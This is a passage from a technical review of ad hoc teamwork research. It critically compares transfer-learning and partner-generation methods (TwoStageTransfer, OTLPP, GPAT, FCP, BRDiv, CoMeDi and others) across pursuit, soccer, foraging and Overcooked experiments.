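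This method was among the best in 20 of 24 tests with small data sets, on problems such as predicting the strength of concrete. A much simpler method, which used cross-validation to choose one weight for the whole source, did significantly better than learning without transfer in 17 of the 24. TwoStageTransfer is closer to the simpler method than to the one it is named after, because its published pseudocode contains no boosting and just applies the simpler method to each past teammate separately.

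*TrBagg* (Kamishima, Hamasaki and Akaho, 2009) proposed the third algorithm, which is based on bagging. It draws many random samples from the combined data, trains a model on each, and uses cross-validation to keep the models that help most with the target. The pursuit data are difficult for this approach because they contain 14,000 past observations for every new one, and a plain random sample would consist almost entirely of past data.

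### The pursuit experiment

The experiment used the same 29 student teams and 500-step trials as the tests without transfer. The agent had records of 50,000 steps for each of the other 28 teams and 100 steps for the current one. Except for the agent that copied the predator it had replaced, all the agents used the PLASTIC-Model planner and differed only in their models of the teammates. Barrett and colleagues give the fullest results in *Making Friends on the Fly*. From best to worst, the agents had:

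1. the teammates' true behaviour;
2. a tree learned from 50,000 steps of the current team;
3. the 28 stored trees of the other teams plus the TwoStageTransfer tree;
4. the 28 stored trees alone;
5. the TwoStageTransfer tree alone;
6. a TrAdaBoost model;
7. a TwoStageTrAdaBoost model;
8. no model, because it copied the replaced predator;
9. a tree learned from the 100 steps of the current team alone;
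10. a TrBagg model.

All the differences were statistically significant. TwoStageTransfer was the best of the four transfer algorithms, the result Barrett and colleagues emphasise. But by itself it did worse than the 28 stored trees, which use no advance observations of the current team. The agent improved on those 28 trees only when it added the TwoStageTransfer tree to them as a 29th.

A likely reason is that an agent with a library keeps learning which entry to use. An agent with 28 trees updates its belief throughout the 500 steps, five times as long as the agent with the transferred tree had watched the team. If the leading tree predicts badly, the agent can shift to another, which an agent with a single tree can't do. Adding the transferred tree to the library combines the two advantages, because the belief moves towards the new tree if it predicts well and the other 28 remain available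 if it doesn't. Barrett and colleagues did not test this explanation.

It would also explain an apparent conflict with Pardoe and Stone, who found that training directly on source data was generally more effective than using models already trained on the sources. Their models could not gather more evidence once testing began, and in the 24 tests they had only two sources to choose from.

TrBagg, which also used data from past teammates, did worse than learning from only the 100 steps of the new teammate's behavior. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the cause was either the simple model TrBagg used as a fallback or the balance between past and new data. They tried several settings, but performance stayed similar. Learning from only the 100 steps also worked poorly, because an agent that planned with a tree learned from them did worse than one that copied the predator it had replaced.

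The comparison may be somewhat unfair to boosting, because limited computing power restricted the settings and both boosting algorithms ran for only ten rounds. Dai and colleagues used 100 rounds and found that TrAdaBoost needed at least 50 to converge in one of their text tasks. TwoStageTransfer was the better choice in the pursuit domain with these settings, but it is unknown how boosting would have done with more computation.

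### One past teammate or several

*Making Friends on the Fly* attributes TwoStageTransfer's success to its ability to combine knowledge from many past teammates. An earlier experiment by Barrett, Stone and colleagues, in *Learning Teammate Models for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, gives some reason to doubt this. The agent received 1,000 steps of observations of the current team, and the researchers measured how long the predators took to catch the prey. One version of the agent used the records of the five most helpful past teams, and another used only those of the most helpful one. Both versions also had a second tree, learned from the current team alone.

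Both did significantly better than an agent that had only the second tree, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Finding one good match among the 28 past teams therefore seems to have provided much of the benefit, and the experiment did not show that combining five was better. Using all 28 was impractical at the time because training on the complete records could take more than 4 gigabytes of memory.

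The teammates in this experiment were also less predictable. To simulate wear and tear, the experimenters gave each predator its own chance of standing still instead of making its move, picked at random between 0 and 20%. The chance was always 10% in the records the agent learned from. Transfer still helped despite this small mismatch.

### How long the agent needs to watch

Barrett and colleagues varied how long the agent watched the current team but kept the records of past teammates the same. The weight formula then adjusts how much those records can count.

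| Steps of the current team | Largest weight of a past observation | One past team counts for at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0002 | 10 steps |
| 100 | 0.002 | 100 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 980 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 8,300 steps |

The TwoStageTransfer tree performed significantly better with 1,000 steps than with 100, but the differences between 10 and 100 steps and between 1,000 and 10,000 were not significant. Even with 10 steps, it performed better than a tree learned from 100 steps without transfer.

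Ten steps provide 40 observed moves, far too few to rank 28 past teams reliably. If the tree was useful anyway, much of its value probably came from what the student predators had in common, such as heading for the prey, and little from the choice of past teams. Even with 100 steps, the transferred tree was worse than the 28 stored trees, so an agent that has watched for only ten steps has no good reason to rely on the transferred tree alone.

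Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. In the earlier experiment, Barrett and colleagues found that inaccuracies in the transferred tree caused a few very long chases. These happened less often with the tree learned only from the current team. They therefore gave the agent both trees, which led to the fastest captures on average, though not significantly faster than with the transferred tree alone.

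Even with both trees, the agent's team failed to catch the prey within 10,000 steps in 13 of the 1,000 trials when the agent had watched for only 10 steps, and in 12 when it had watched for 100. The reported averages leave these trials out, so they overstate the agent's performance. The later experiments count captures in 500 steps, which keeps bad trials in the average but limits how much each one can lower it.

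### Limits of a better teammate model

TwoStageTransfer improves the prediction of a teammate's next move, but its cross-validation weights every move equally, as PLASTIC's update rule does. In the kitchen with two counters, TwoStageTransfer could therefore also favour a model that predicts the ingredients correctly but gets the counter wrong.

The transferred tree also stays the same once play begins. The agent observes its teammates for another 500 steps, but it uses these observations only to update its belief over the trees it already has. Barrett and colleagues note that the agent could keep improving its models, and that they held the data fixed to compare the algorithms. Repeating the whole procedure during play would be slow. If each evaluation used ten-fold cross-validation, 560 evaluations would require training 5,600 trees, or 3,300 with a limit of five past teams. *Making Friends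 on the Fly* mentions a method from outside teamwork that transfers from several sources as new data arrive, with a guarantee relative to learning from all the data at once, and suggests that PLASTIC could incorporate such methods.

Outside research on teamwork, Bernardino, Smailagic and Siewiorek (2019) modified a multi-source version of TrAdaBoost so that the weight of each observation depends on the ratio between the amounts of source and target data, which also appears in TwoStageTransfer's formula. Their version outperformed the original as the number of target observations grew. This could be useful for an agent that keeps collecting observations of its teammate, although they did not test it with such an agent.

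The past records must also describe the same kind of situation and the same choice of moves as the new ones, so an agent cannot add soccer records to a pursuit tree. *Few-Shot Teamwork* (2022) describes a harder problem, in which agents with skills from different source tasks must form a team for a new task. They get more time to adapt than ad hoc teamwork normally allows. According to the paper, methods based on teammate types, including the 2013 pursuit agent, are unlikely to work there because the agents know nothing about one another's source tasks.

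Even within a single task, the agent needs a planner and accurate knowledge of the environment to turn better predictions of its teammates into better actions. The agent had both in pursuit, the only task in which Barrett and colleagues tested TwoStageTransfer. In half field offense, a more accurate model of a new team might help PLASTIC-Policy choose among its stored policies, but the model would not give the agent a policy suited to that team.

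## Starting a new policy from the closest stored policy

In soccer, an agent that meets an unfamiliar team needs a new policy. It could learn one from scratch, but the original PLASTIC-Policy agent played 100,000 episodes with each team to build its library. Neves and Sardinha try to shorten this by starting from a policy that the agent already has. Their agent, OTLPP (Online Transfer Learning for PLASTIC-Policy), works in four steps:

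1. It plays with the new teammate as PLASTIC-Policy would, following the most probable entry in its library and updating its belief.
2. After 25 games, it picks the entry that is most probable at that point.
3. It copies the neural network behind that entry's policy into a new network.
4. It trains the new network on its further games with the new teammate.

Unlike selection alone, this can produce a policy that the library never contained.

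### What the agent copies

OTLPP stores each policy as a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a). The network takes 12 numbers that describe the situation, such as the positions of the agent, its teammate and the ball, and how much of the goal is open. It passes them through three layers of 512 units and outputs 11 estimates, one for each action. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, about 538,000 numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next layer.

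Training works much like the fitted Q iteration described earlier. Suppose the network estimates the value of a pass at 300. The agent passes, receives the usual −1 for a step without a goal, and reaches a situation where the network estimates the value of the best action at 500. With γ = 0.995, the estimate for the pass should have been −1 + 0.995 × 500 = 496.5, so training adjusts the network's weights to move the estimate closer to that. The agent stores up to 250,000 past steps and trains on random batches of 64, because consecutive moments of a game are too similar to learn from reliably.

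Neves and Sardinha copied all the weights, reasoning that the game and its goal stay the same and that much of what worked with the old teammate should work with the new one. A designer could also copy only the layers nearest the input, which tend to hold general features of a situation, and start the later layers from random values. Freezing the copied layers, so that training changes only the rest, can make learning more stable. Neves and Sardinha suggest copying only the early layers when a new team changes the problem more, but they did not test this.

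If the agent copies every weight, the new network gives exactly the same estimates as the old one, so the agent plays as well after the copy as it did before. The last set of weights, which turns the final layer into the 11 estimates, makes up only about 1% of the total, but if those weights were random, the estimates would be nearly useless and the agent would have to relearn which action to take. It might still learn faster than from scratch. The drawback of copying everything is that the estimates are based on playing with the old teammate. For example, they may put a high value on passing into a space that only the old teammate would run into.

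### The half field offense experiment

Neves and Sardinha tested OTLPP in two-against-two half field offense with five possible teammates: agent2d, aut, gliders and helios from the 2013 RoboCup competition, and receptivity from 2019. Developers in different countries wrote these teammates independently. The two defenders always used agent2d. To test each teammate as a held-out one, the researchers removed its entry from the library and left the other four. The original soccer tests of PLASTIC-Policy had no held-out teammates.

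To follow the agent's progress, Neves and Sardinha saved its network at various points in training and had each saved version play 200 games. They did the same for an agent that learned from scratch. OTLPP had a large jumpstart, beginning well ahead of that agent at a level they describe as close to optimal.

But PLASTIC-Policy would have had much the same jumpstart, because immediately after the copy, the new network plays exactly like the stored policy it came from. Its lead over an untrained network therefore shows how well an old policy works with a new teammate before any extra training. Judging the effect of that training requires comparing OTLPP with PLASTIC-Policy. Neves and Sardinha gave both agents the same four stored policies and report the average fraction of games that ended in a goal over 100,000 games.

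| Held-out teammate | OTLPP | PLASTIC-Policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| receptivity | 0.52 | 0.47 | +0.05 |
| aut | 0.58 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| helios | 0.62 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| gliders | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

OTLPP scored lowest with agent2d, at 0.40. Across the four teammates in the table, it scored just under two more goals per hundred games than PLASTIC-Policy.

That is a small gain for 100,000 games of practice with the new teammate, as many as the original PLASTIC-Policy agent needed to learn a policy from scratch. The most likely reason is that the stored policies were already good, which left little for OTLPP's later training to improve. The earlier two-attacker tests also suggest this, since choosing the right policy for each team scored only slightly better than using a single all-purpose policy.

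With gliders, OTLPP, which kept learning, did worse than PLASTIC-Policy, which didn't. This isn't negative transfer as usually defined, because both agents used what they had learned from past teammates, but it suggests that further training can spoil a working policy. As a Q-network's estimates shift, its choice of actions can get worse, and a learning agent also has to try some actions at random. PLASTIC-Policy also had the advantage of still being able to switch to a different entry after the 25th game, when OTLPP had committed to one. Neves and Sardinha don't examine which of these caused the difference.

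Neves and Sardinha conclude that OTLPP is almost always an improvement, which seems generous to me. It did better with three of the four teammates in the table, once by only 0.01. If each average covers all 100,000 games, luck in individual games can explain very little of these differences. Luck in training could explain more, because two runs of the same learning method can end with noticeably different policies. The paper gives no measure of spread for these averages, so it's hard to say whether OTLPP would do better with the same three teammates in a second set of runs.

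An average over 100,000 games also doesn't show when the improvement came. With receptivity, an agent that scored 0.47 for the first 50,000 games and 0.57 for the rest would average 0.52, but the improvement would come far too late for a robot that joins a team for an afternoon. Tests of the saved networks don't show the timing either if the networks played without the random actions that a learning agent takes. When Neves and Sardinha trained the library policies, the agent chose 80% of its actions at random at first, falling gradually to 5% over 100,000 steps. They don't say whether they repeated this schedule after copying a stored policy. If they did, the new teammate would have had a much worse partner at first than the tests suggest.

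### Choosing which policy to copy

The general version of OTLPP copies a network once the belief in one entry is high enough. In the experiment, Neves and Sardinha instead copied it after a fixed 25 games, because the agent almost always identifies its team correctly by then. That reasoning applies to teams in the library, but a held-out teammate has no correct entry, and the agent's belief in one entry can become just as high when every entry fits badly.

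Neither condition tests whether the teammate is new. After 25 games with a familiar teammate, OTLPP would start retraining a copy of a policy that was already right, and the gliders result shows that this can be harmful. The kind of novelty test described earlier could prevent this. The published procedure also doesn't add the newly learned policy to the library, so an agent that met the same teammate again would have to start over. A designer could easily add a step that saves the policy.

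OTLPP also chooses its source by comparing only the new teammate's two coordinates with its records, ignoring the ball, the opponents and the agent itself. That makes sense for identifying a teammate, but the best policy to start from is the one that scores most or that training can improve fastest. Two attackers might run along the same paths even though one usually shoots and the other usually passes back.

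An agent that expects to train for 100,000 games could instead choose its starting policy by testing how often each stored policy scores. It would need about 800 games with each policy to distinguish one that scores in 55% of games from one that scores in 50%, if the difference must be twice its standard error. Testing four policies would take 3,200 games, or about 3% of the total. Watching movements is much faster, which matters if the agent has only a few games with its teammate, but then it doesn't have time to retrain a network either.

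Finally, OTLPP uses only one source and ignores what the other three entries could contribute. TwoStageTransfer could combine several past teams because it pooled observations, which mean the same thing whichever team they came from. But averaging the weights of separately trained networks would usually produce a useless network, because the same unit may respond to an open goal in one and to a nearby defender in another. Neves and Sardinha leave transfer from several teams to future work.

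### When the agent cannot see the whole pitch

*Ad Hoc Teamwork using Approximate Representations* (Sousa, 2022) adapts PLASTIC-Policy to soccer players with a partial view of the game. The agent, POPP (Partially Observable PLASTIC-Policy), uses Q-networks with a memory of earlier observations, so it can account for a player who has just moved out of sight. POPP only selects among stored policies and doesn't copy weights into a new network or keep learning with the new teammate, although Sousa describes the approach as transfer learning.

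POPP had policies for three teammates: aut, helios and base (another name for agent2d). Sousa tested it with these and three unfamiliar teammates, in 1,000 trials of 25 games. With a partial view, POPP scored in about 42% of games, compared with 72% for the original teams playing with two of their own attackers. POPP clearly beat a version of PLASTIC-Policy whose networks had no memory.

POPP scored about as often with unfamiliar teammates as with familiar ones. Sousa takes this as a sign of successful transfer, but the policies' tendency to pass could also explain this. Shooting often failed when the agent lacked information about the game, so the policies had learned to pass to the teammate whenever possible. If every stored policy mostly passes, it hardly matters which one the agent picks or whether it has met the teammate before.

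POPP was also rather bad at recognising one of its familiar teammates. After 25 games with helios, it still gave all three entries almost equal probability, with base slightly ahead. Sousa suggests that this happened partly because base is unpredictable. Its records cover an unusually wide range of situations, so the agent can often find a close match in them even when it's playing with someone else. OTLPP uses the same kind of records, so it could make the same mistake and copy the policy with the most varied records instead of the most similar teammate's policy. However, OTLPP did have a better view of the game, which should make recognition easier.

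Sousa also observed that base plays more like helios than like aut. When Neves and Sardinha held out helios, its relative agent2d was still in the library. Their title calls the teammates completely unknown, but helios, at least, probably wasn't very different from those the agent knew.

### Transferring the environment or the experiences

A Q-network mixes knowledge of the game with knowledge of the teammate. The value it computes for a pass depends on how the ball rolls and where the teammate runs, and only the first stays the same with a new teammate. An agent that copies the network has to copy both kinds of knowledge.

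*TEAMSTER* (Ribeiro, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by learning separate models of the environment and the teammates, which correspond to the two factors in the formula from the first section. With a new team, the agent keeps the environment model and has to learn only the teammates' behaviour. In four test domains, this made it more robust and efficient than PLASTIC-Policy, which relearns the effects of the environment for every team. It was also more flexible than PLASTIC-Model, which needs the designer to supply a perfect model of the environment. However, the agent has to plan with learned models that are slightly wrong.

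An agent can also pass on experiences. In the half field offense tests of *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attackers shared a limited number of selected experiences every 400 games. They scored up to 2.5 times as often as attackers that learned without sharing, although the benefit became noticeable only in the second half of training. The attackers that shared were learning at the same time, so the result doesn't show that old experiences help with a new teammate. A designer could try this in OTLPP by adding some records from past teams to the new network's training data. Some of those records would show an old teammate doing things that the new one never does, so the agent would need a way to give them less weight.

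### Combining stored policies at every step

Sometimes no stored policy is a good starting point but several of them together contain the necessary skills. Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, built an agent for this case, called GPAT. It doesn't train with the new team or try to identify it. At every step, it compares the values that all its stored policies give to all its possible actions and takes the action with the highest value:

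action = argmax over a of [ max over i of Q_i(s, a) ]

Q_i(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following stored policy i. Because this value depends on the state, the agent can follow one policy for the first half of a game and another for the second.

GPAT usually calculates these values from successor features, which are forecasts of how often each rewarded event will happen. In a foraging game, they are the numbers of red, orange and yellow objects the team can expect to collect, with later objects counting slightly less. The agent multiplies each number by the reward for that colour and adds the results. If only the rewards change, the forecasts stay correct, and the combined policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as every stored policy. Researchers call this generalized policy improvement.

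The guarantee doesn't hold with a new teammate. The rewards stay the same, but the forecasts are wrong because they were learned with a different teammate. Suppose the agent has one policy that collects red objects, learned with a teammate that collected orange and yellow, and another that collects orange, learned with a teammate that collected red and yellow. The new teammate collects only yellow. All the red objects are gone, and five orange and five yellow ones remain. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, the red policy has a forecast value of 10, because its old teammate would have collected all ten. The orange policy also has a forecast value of 10, with five objects from the agent and five from its old teammate. The agent therefore has no reason to switch to orange, even though the red policy would now collect nothing.

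Nigam and colleagues therefore calculate the values from difference rewards, which measure the agent's own contribution:

Δr = r(s, a, b) − average over a′ of r(s, a′, b)

Here a is the agent's action, b is what the teammates do, and a′ ranges over all the actions available to the agent. If a teammate picks up an object, the team receives its reward whatever the agent does, so Δr is 0. If the agent picks it up, Δr is close to 1, because most other actions would have earned nothing. In the example, the red policy is now worth about 0 and the orange policy nearly 5, so the agent switches. The values still come from games with the old teammates, so the guarantee still does not hold, but the old teammates affect the values less.

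Nigam and colleagues compared GPAT with the best single policy in the library and with one policy trained with all the past teams. The table gives each agent's score as a percentage of the score of an agent trained with the new team.

| Task | GPAT | Best single stored policy | One policy trained with all past teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, half of the stored skills useful | 96% | 80% | 74% |
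| Foraging, all of them useful | 94% | 77% | 82% |
| Foraging, none of them useful | 70% | 77% | 81% |
| Catching four prey with two teammates | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| Overcooked | 36% | 2% | 5% |

The researchers picked the best stored policy themselves, so its score is the most that PLASTIC-Policy could achieve by settling on one entry and the highest level from which OTLPP could start training. In Overcooked, the soup needed an onion and a tomato, but one stored policy added only tomatoes and the other only onions, and the new teammate preferred to handle the dishes. Copying either network would have given the agent almost no jumpstart. The large jumpstart in soccer therefore depended on having at least one stored policy that already worked with the new teammate.

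GPAT's own weakness is clearest in the second and third rows, which use the same two stored policies, one for red objects and one for orange. In the second row the new teammate collects yellow, so the agent should collect red and orange, and it does. In the third row the new teammate collects red and orange, so the agent should collect yellow, which neither stored policy does. GPAT did worse there than following one stored policy throughout. It chooses its actions only from the current state and has no belief about its teammate, so it can't account for the teammate's preferences until they have changed what is on the grid.

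Difference rewards helped GPAT in the second row, where it scored only 82% without them, but hurt it in the third, where it scored 77% without them. A likely reason is that GPAT always uses the highest value, which can come from the policy whose forecast is most wrong.

These tests also suited the method in some ways. Nigam and colleagues chose teammates with clear preferences for certain objects or jobs, so the necessary skills were easy to separate and recombine. They also listed by hand the events to forecast. A foraging version without this list scored 90% and 93% in the first two rows, but it needed 2,500 games to learn its values, whereas the standard version needed 10 to adapt its forecasts to difference rewards.

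In *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, Nigam (2026) plans to make the forecasts depend on the teammate. The network would receive a short numerical description of the teammate's policy as an extra input, and the agent would infer this description from the new teammate's behavior. The agent could then adapt by changing a few numbers instead of retraining a whole network. Nigam mentions theoretical results for this method but reports no experiments with it. The method would work only if the network had trained with enough different teammates to make sensible forecasts for new descriptions.

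## Training one policy on many partners or many tasks

Instead of keeping a separate entry for each past teammate, an agent can have one network that has trained with all of them. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward over N training partners:

π* = argmax over π of (1/N) · Σ_i J(π, τ_i)

Barrett and colleagues' single soccer policy, trained on data from all seven teams, was an early example of this approach. It chose actions from the current situation alone, so it had to treat every team the same way. Newer agents usually have a recurrent network, whose memory of the game so far lets one policy behave differently with different partners. In the soup game, an agent that can't tell the onion carrier from the plate carrier should do every job itself, which scores 120. If an agent with memory did every job for the first tenth of the game and recognised its partner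 by then, it would score about 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 200 = 192.

The network also has to learn only once what is true with every partner, such as how long soup takes to cook or that two chefs can't stand on the same square. This knowledge carries over to a new partner even if nothing else does.

### Generating the partners

Few designers have dozens of past teammates to train with, so most researchers generate them. The simplest method is Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* to train an agent to play Overcooked. They first trained 32 agents, each paired with a copy of itself. Each agent started from different random weights so that the agents would develop different habits. They saved each one before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners of varying skill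 without extra training. They then froze these partners and trained the FCP agent with all of them.

The saved beginners turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps, over five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full FCP | Only fully trained partners | Only fully trained partners, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
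| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the beginners also cut the number of partners from 96 to 32, which may explain part of the drop. But varying the design of the 32 networks recovered some of it without adding partners, so variety mattered too. In a study with 114 people, FCP delivered more soups than the other agents, and participants preferred it as a partner. The participants often stood still, as beginners do but fully trained agents rarely do.

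Different starting weights don't guarantee partners that are different in a useful way. Two chefs may take different routes to the same pot and need exactly the same response. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. Their method, BRDiv, trains K partners together with a best response to each. Write C_ij for the reward when partner i plays with the best response to partner j. BRDiv looks for the partners that maximise

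Σ_i C_ii + Σ_{i≠j} (C_ii − C_ij) + Σ_{i≠j} (C_ii − C_ji)

The first sum rewards each partner for scoring well with its own best response, which keeps out partners with whom nobody could succeed. The second rewards partner i for doing worse with a response meant for another partner. The third rewards the response to partner i for doing worse with other partners. The second and third sums are equal over all pairs, so the objective simplifies to (2K − 1) · Σ_i C_ii − 2 · Σ_{i≠j} C_ij.

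With the made-up soup scores, an onion carrier and a plate carrier have C_11 = C_22 = 200 and C_12 = C_21 = 0, so the objective is 3 × 400 − 0 = 1,200. Two onion carriers who take different routes score 200 in all four combinations, so the objective is 3 × 400 − 2 × 400 = 400. BRDiv therefore gives the first pair a higher score, although a measure that only compared movements might score the second pair higher.

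Rahman and colleagues gave the generated partners and their best responses to a PLASTIC-Policy agent, so generated partners can also fill a library. In a foraging task with three objects, the partners covered all six orders in which a team could collect the objects. Agents that used BRDiv's partners generally did better with unfamiliar, near-optimal teammates than agents that used partners from earlier methods. They did worse in a cooking task because many of the test teammates were good at only part of the job, and the objective's first sum steers training away from such teammates.

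BRDiv's objective also has a loophole. A partner can lower C_ij by needing a different response, but refusing to cooperate with anyone it doesn't recognise works just as well. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes how agents trained this way can develop a "handshake", in which a chef puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. If its partner picks the plate up, the two cook as usual, and otherwise the chef sabotages the game. Such partners look very different in the scores even if they cook exactly the same way.

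CoMeDi trains partners one after another. Each new partner earns points for playing well with its own copy and loses points for playing well with the most compatible earlier partner. It also earns points in "mixed play", where the opening moves come partly from games with its copy and partly from games with the earlier partner. From a random point on, it plays only with its copy, and only the rewards after that point count. The new partner can no longer treat a failed handshake as a sign that it should score low, so sabotage would reduce its reward.

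Sarkar and colleagues tested this on a game in which two players move along a line of five positions and lose heavily if either steps off. Without mixed play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of games between the new partner and the earlier one. With a small weight on mixed play, this never happened. With too large a weight, the new partner copied the earlier one's play exactly in 24% of games, which reduced the variety the method was meant to create.

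They then trained one agent on eight generated partners and tested it with 25 people in an Overcooked kitchen. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for the version without mixed play and 3.25 for an expert human partner. Of the situations that clearly matched one of the eight partners, half matched the first, which came from ordinary self-play, and three of the partners were never the best match. So some of the generated variety was no use with these people, though five of the 25 mostly followed habits other than the first partner's.

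ROTATE, a newer method, generates partners in response to the ad hoc agent's weaknesses. According to *JaxAHT*, it alternates between two steps. It first looks for a partner τ with the largest gap

J(BR(τ), τ) − J(π, τ)

where π is the agent's current policy, and then trains the agent with all the partners found so far. The first term rules out partners with whom nobody could do well. To discourage sabotage, ROTATE applies the gap to individual situations as well as to the game as a whole.

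### Describing the partner with numbers

A recurrent network trained only on reward may not keep track of who its partner is. LIAM and MeLIBA add a second training goal to make sure it does. Both compress the history of the game into a short list of numbers, which the policy receives with its current observation.

LIAM learns these numbers with an autoencoder. One network turns the agent's own observations and actions into the list, and a second reconstructs what the teammate saw and did from that list. If the list leaves out something important about the teammate, the reconstruction is inaccurate, and training adjusts the first network. The second network is needed only during training. MeLIBA trains with many partners to become good at inferring what an unfamiliar one is like, and its description of a partner can represent how uncertain it still is.

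Such a list replaces the belief over library entries. A chef who carries onions 70% of the time can have a description between those of an "onion carrier" and a "plate carrier", and the policy can respond to it without switching between the two entries. This works only if the policy has practised with similar descriptions. For a partner unlike any in training, the network still produces numbers, but they may not show that they are unreliable.

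### The JaxAHT benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on different partners and with different amounts of training, which made the results hard to compare. The *JaxAHT* benchmark of September 2026 tested the methods under the same conditions on five tasks: Level-Based Foraging on 7-by-7 and 12-by-12 grids, two Overcooked kitchens (Cramped Room and Coordination Ring), and Mini Hanabi, a version of the card game with three colours and three ranks. The full card game would have taken too much computation.

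For each method and task, the researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They picked the best combination using validation partners that were in neither training nor the final test. The settings made a large difference, so a method can look better than its rivals simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

They then trained each method five times with its chosen settings. Methods that generate partners got 195 million steps in total, and agents that trained with ready-made partners got 30 million. They doubled both numbers in Coordination Ring, where learning is slower. The test partners included hand-written programs, trained agents and, in foraging and Overcooked, imitations of human players. They divided the score with each test partner by the estimated score of that partner's best response, so that a weak partner wouldn't lower the agent's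 result.

No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one. FCP did well even though later methods were invented largely to fix its lack of variety. The researchers suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled computation less carefully. Some of the test partners were also made with the same methods as the training partners. Using test partners from ordinary self-play and CoMeDi may have helped FCP and CoMeDi, although some test partners came from BRDiv too, and it wasn't among the strongest methods.

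The benchmark also compared LIAM and MeLIBA with an agent with the same recurrent network but no second training goal. All three trained with partners from FCP and, separately, with partners from CoMeDi.

| Task | Effect of explicit partner modelling |
|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging, both grids | Little or none |
| Mini Hanabi | LIAM and MeLIBA scored markedly lower than the plain agent |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | Both scored higher, MeLIBA by more |
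| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | MeLIBA scored higher |

The paper's main text reports that MeLIBA has an advantage in Overcooked with both sets of training partners, but a caption limits this advantage to the more diverse partners from CoMeDi.

The researchers attribute this to the roles in Overcooked. If one chef carries onions, the other should handle the dishes, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. In games where the best response changes less, a description of the partner adds little, and learning to produce one can interfere with learning to score. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test it directly, because the games also differ in many other ways. A proper test would vary the roles within a single game.

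As mentioned at the start, some broadly trained agents outscored the specialists that served as estimated best responses. The proposed explanation is transfer: a hard partner may give a beginner almost no reward to learn from, but an agent that has already learned the game with easier partners can do well with that same partner.

The comparison is uneven, though, because each specialist trained for 10 million steps and the broad agents trained for at least 30 million. A specialist with more time might have caught up. However, the specialist spent all its steps with the partner used in the test, which the broad agents had never met. In these cases, experience with other partners therefore helped more than 10 million steps with the test partner. This is good evidence that transfer can raise the score an agent reaches with a realistic amount of training, but it doesn't show that transfer raises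 the highest score possible with unlimited training. The researchers suggest starting each specialist's training from a broadly trained agent, which would help any method that depends on estimated best responses.

### Partner models without a modelling goal

An agent trained only to maximize reward may also learn to model its partner. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained recurrent agents in Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve soup (*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, 2025). The agent couldn't see these speeds, but it could tell its partner at any moment which of the two jobs to do.

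After training, the agent gave unfamiliar partners more of the job they were faster at. It delivered more soups than an agent without memory or one trained with a single partner. These partners were only partly new. In training, a partner had to wait 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions, and in the test 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Only 0 and 10 were outside the training range, each by one step, and some combinations of waits could have come up in both training and the test.

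The researchers tested what the agents remembered by using a simple linear formula to predict the partner's speeds from the network's memory. The predictions were no better than chance at the start of a game but became more accurate as it went on. They were most accurate for the agent that had trained with many partners, and least accurate for an agent that had met the same variety of partners but couldn't choose their jobs. Even the agent that had trained with only one partner carried more information about its partner's speed than the agent that couldn't choose jobs. Training with varied partners, then, didn't produce a good partner model unless the agent also had a way to use one.

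The agents could also adjust during a game. When the experimenters replaced a partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent moved the new partner to the other job, and soup production recovered. The agent had trained with such replacements, which gave it an incentive to keep checking its partner's strengths.

In another experiment, the agent could see only its own square and what it was holding, and its partners ranged from reliable to mostly random. It still delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a similar agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. Apparently an agent can learn a good deal about a partner just from whether the soup gets made.

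*JaxAHT* cites this work to explain why explicit modelling didn't help in foraging and Mini Hanabi, since a recurrent agent may already have the model it needs. But Mon-Williams and colleagues ran their experiments in Overcooked, the one game where explicit modelling did help. The difference may be that their agent could assign jobs to its partner, and it learned much less about the partner without this power. The agents in the benchmark never had it, which would leave more for LIAM and MeLIBA to add. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of modelling with and without this power.

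### Training on many tasks

The methods so far vary the partner but keep the task the same. *Few-Shot Teamwork* proposes varying both. In its example, two defenders who have practised defensive drills join two attackers who have practised attacking drills, and the four get a limited amount of practice together at five-a-side football. This might be only tens or hundreds of steps if the aim is to cooperate with strangers. It could be millions if the aim is just to train a team in fewer steps, as long as the total stays well below what training from scratch would take. The proposal assumes that in some situations of the final task, some players can act just as they did in the drills. The paper defines the problem but contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well any agent can solve it.

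In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether varying only the task, while training each agent with its own copy, would also help it with new partners. Their program for generating Overcooked kitchens can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. It takes the walls from one of five standard kitchens, places the pots, plates, onions and serving counters at random, and sometimes rotates the result. Their agent, CEC, trained for 3 billion steps, as did its rivals. The rivals included an FCP agent and E3T, which trains with a partly random copy of itself and learns to predict its partner's actions. Both trained separately for each standard kitchen.

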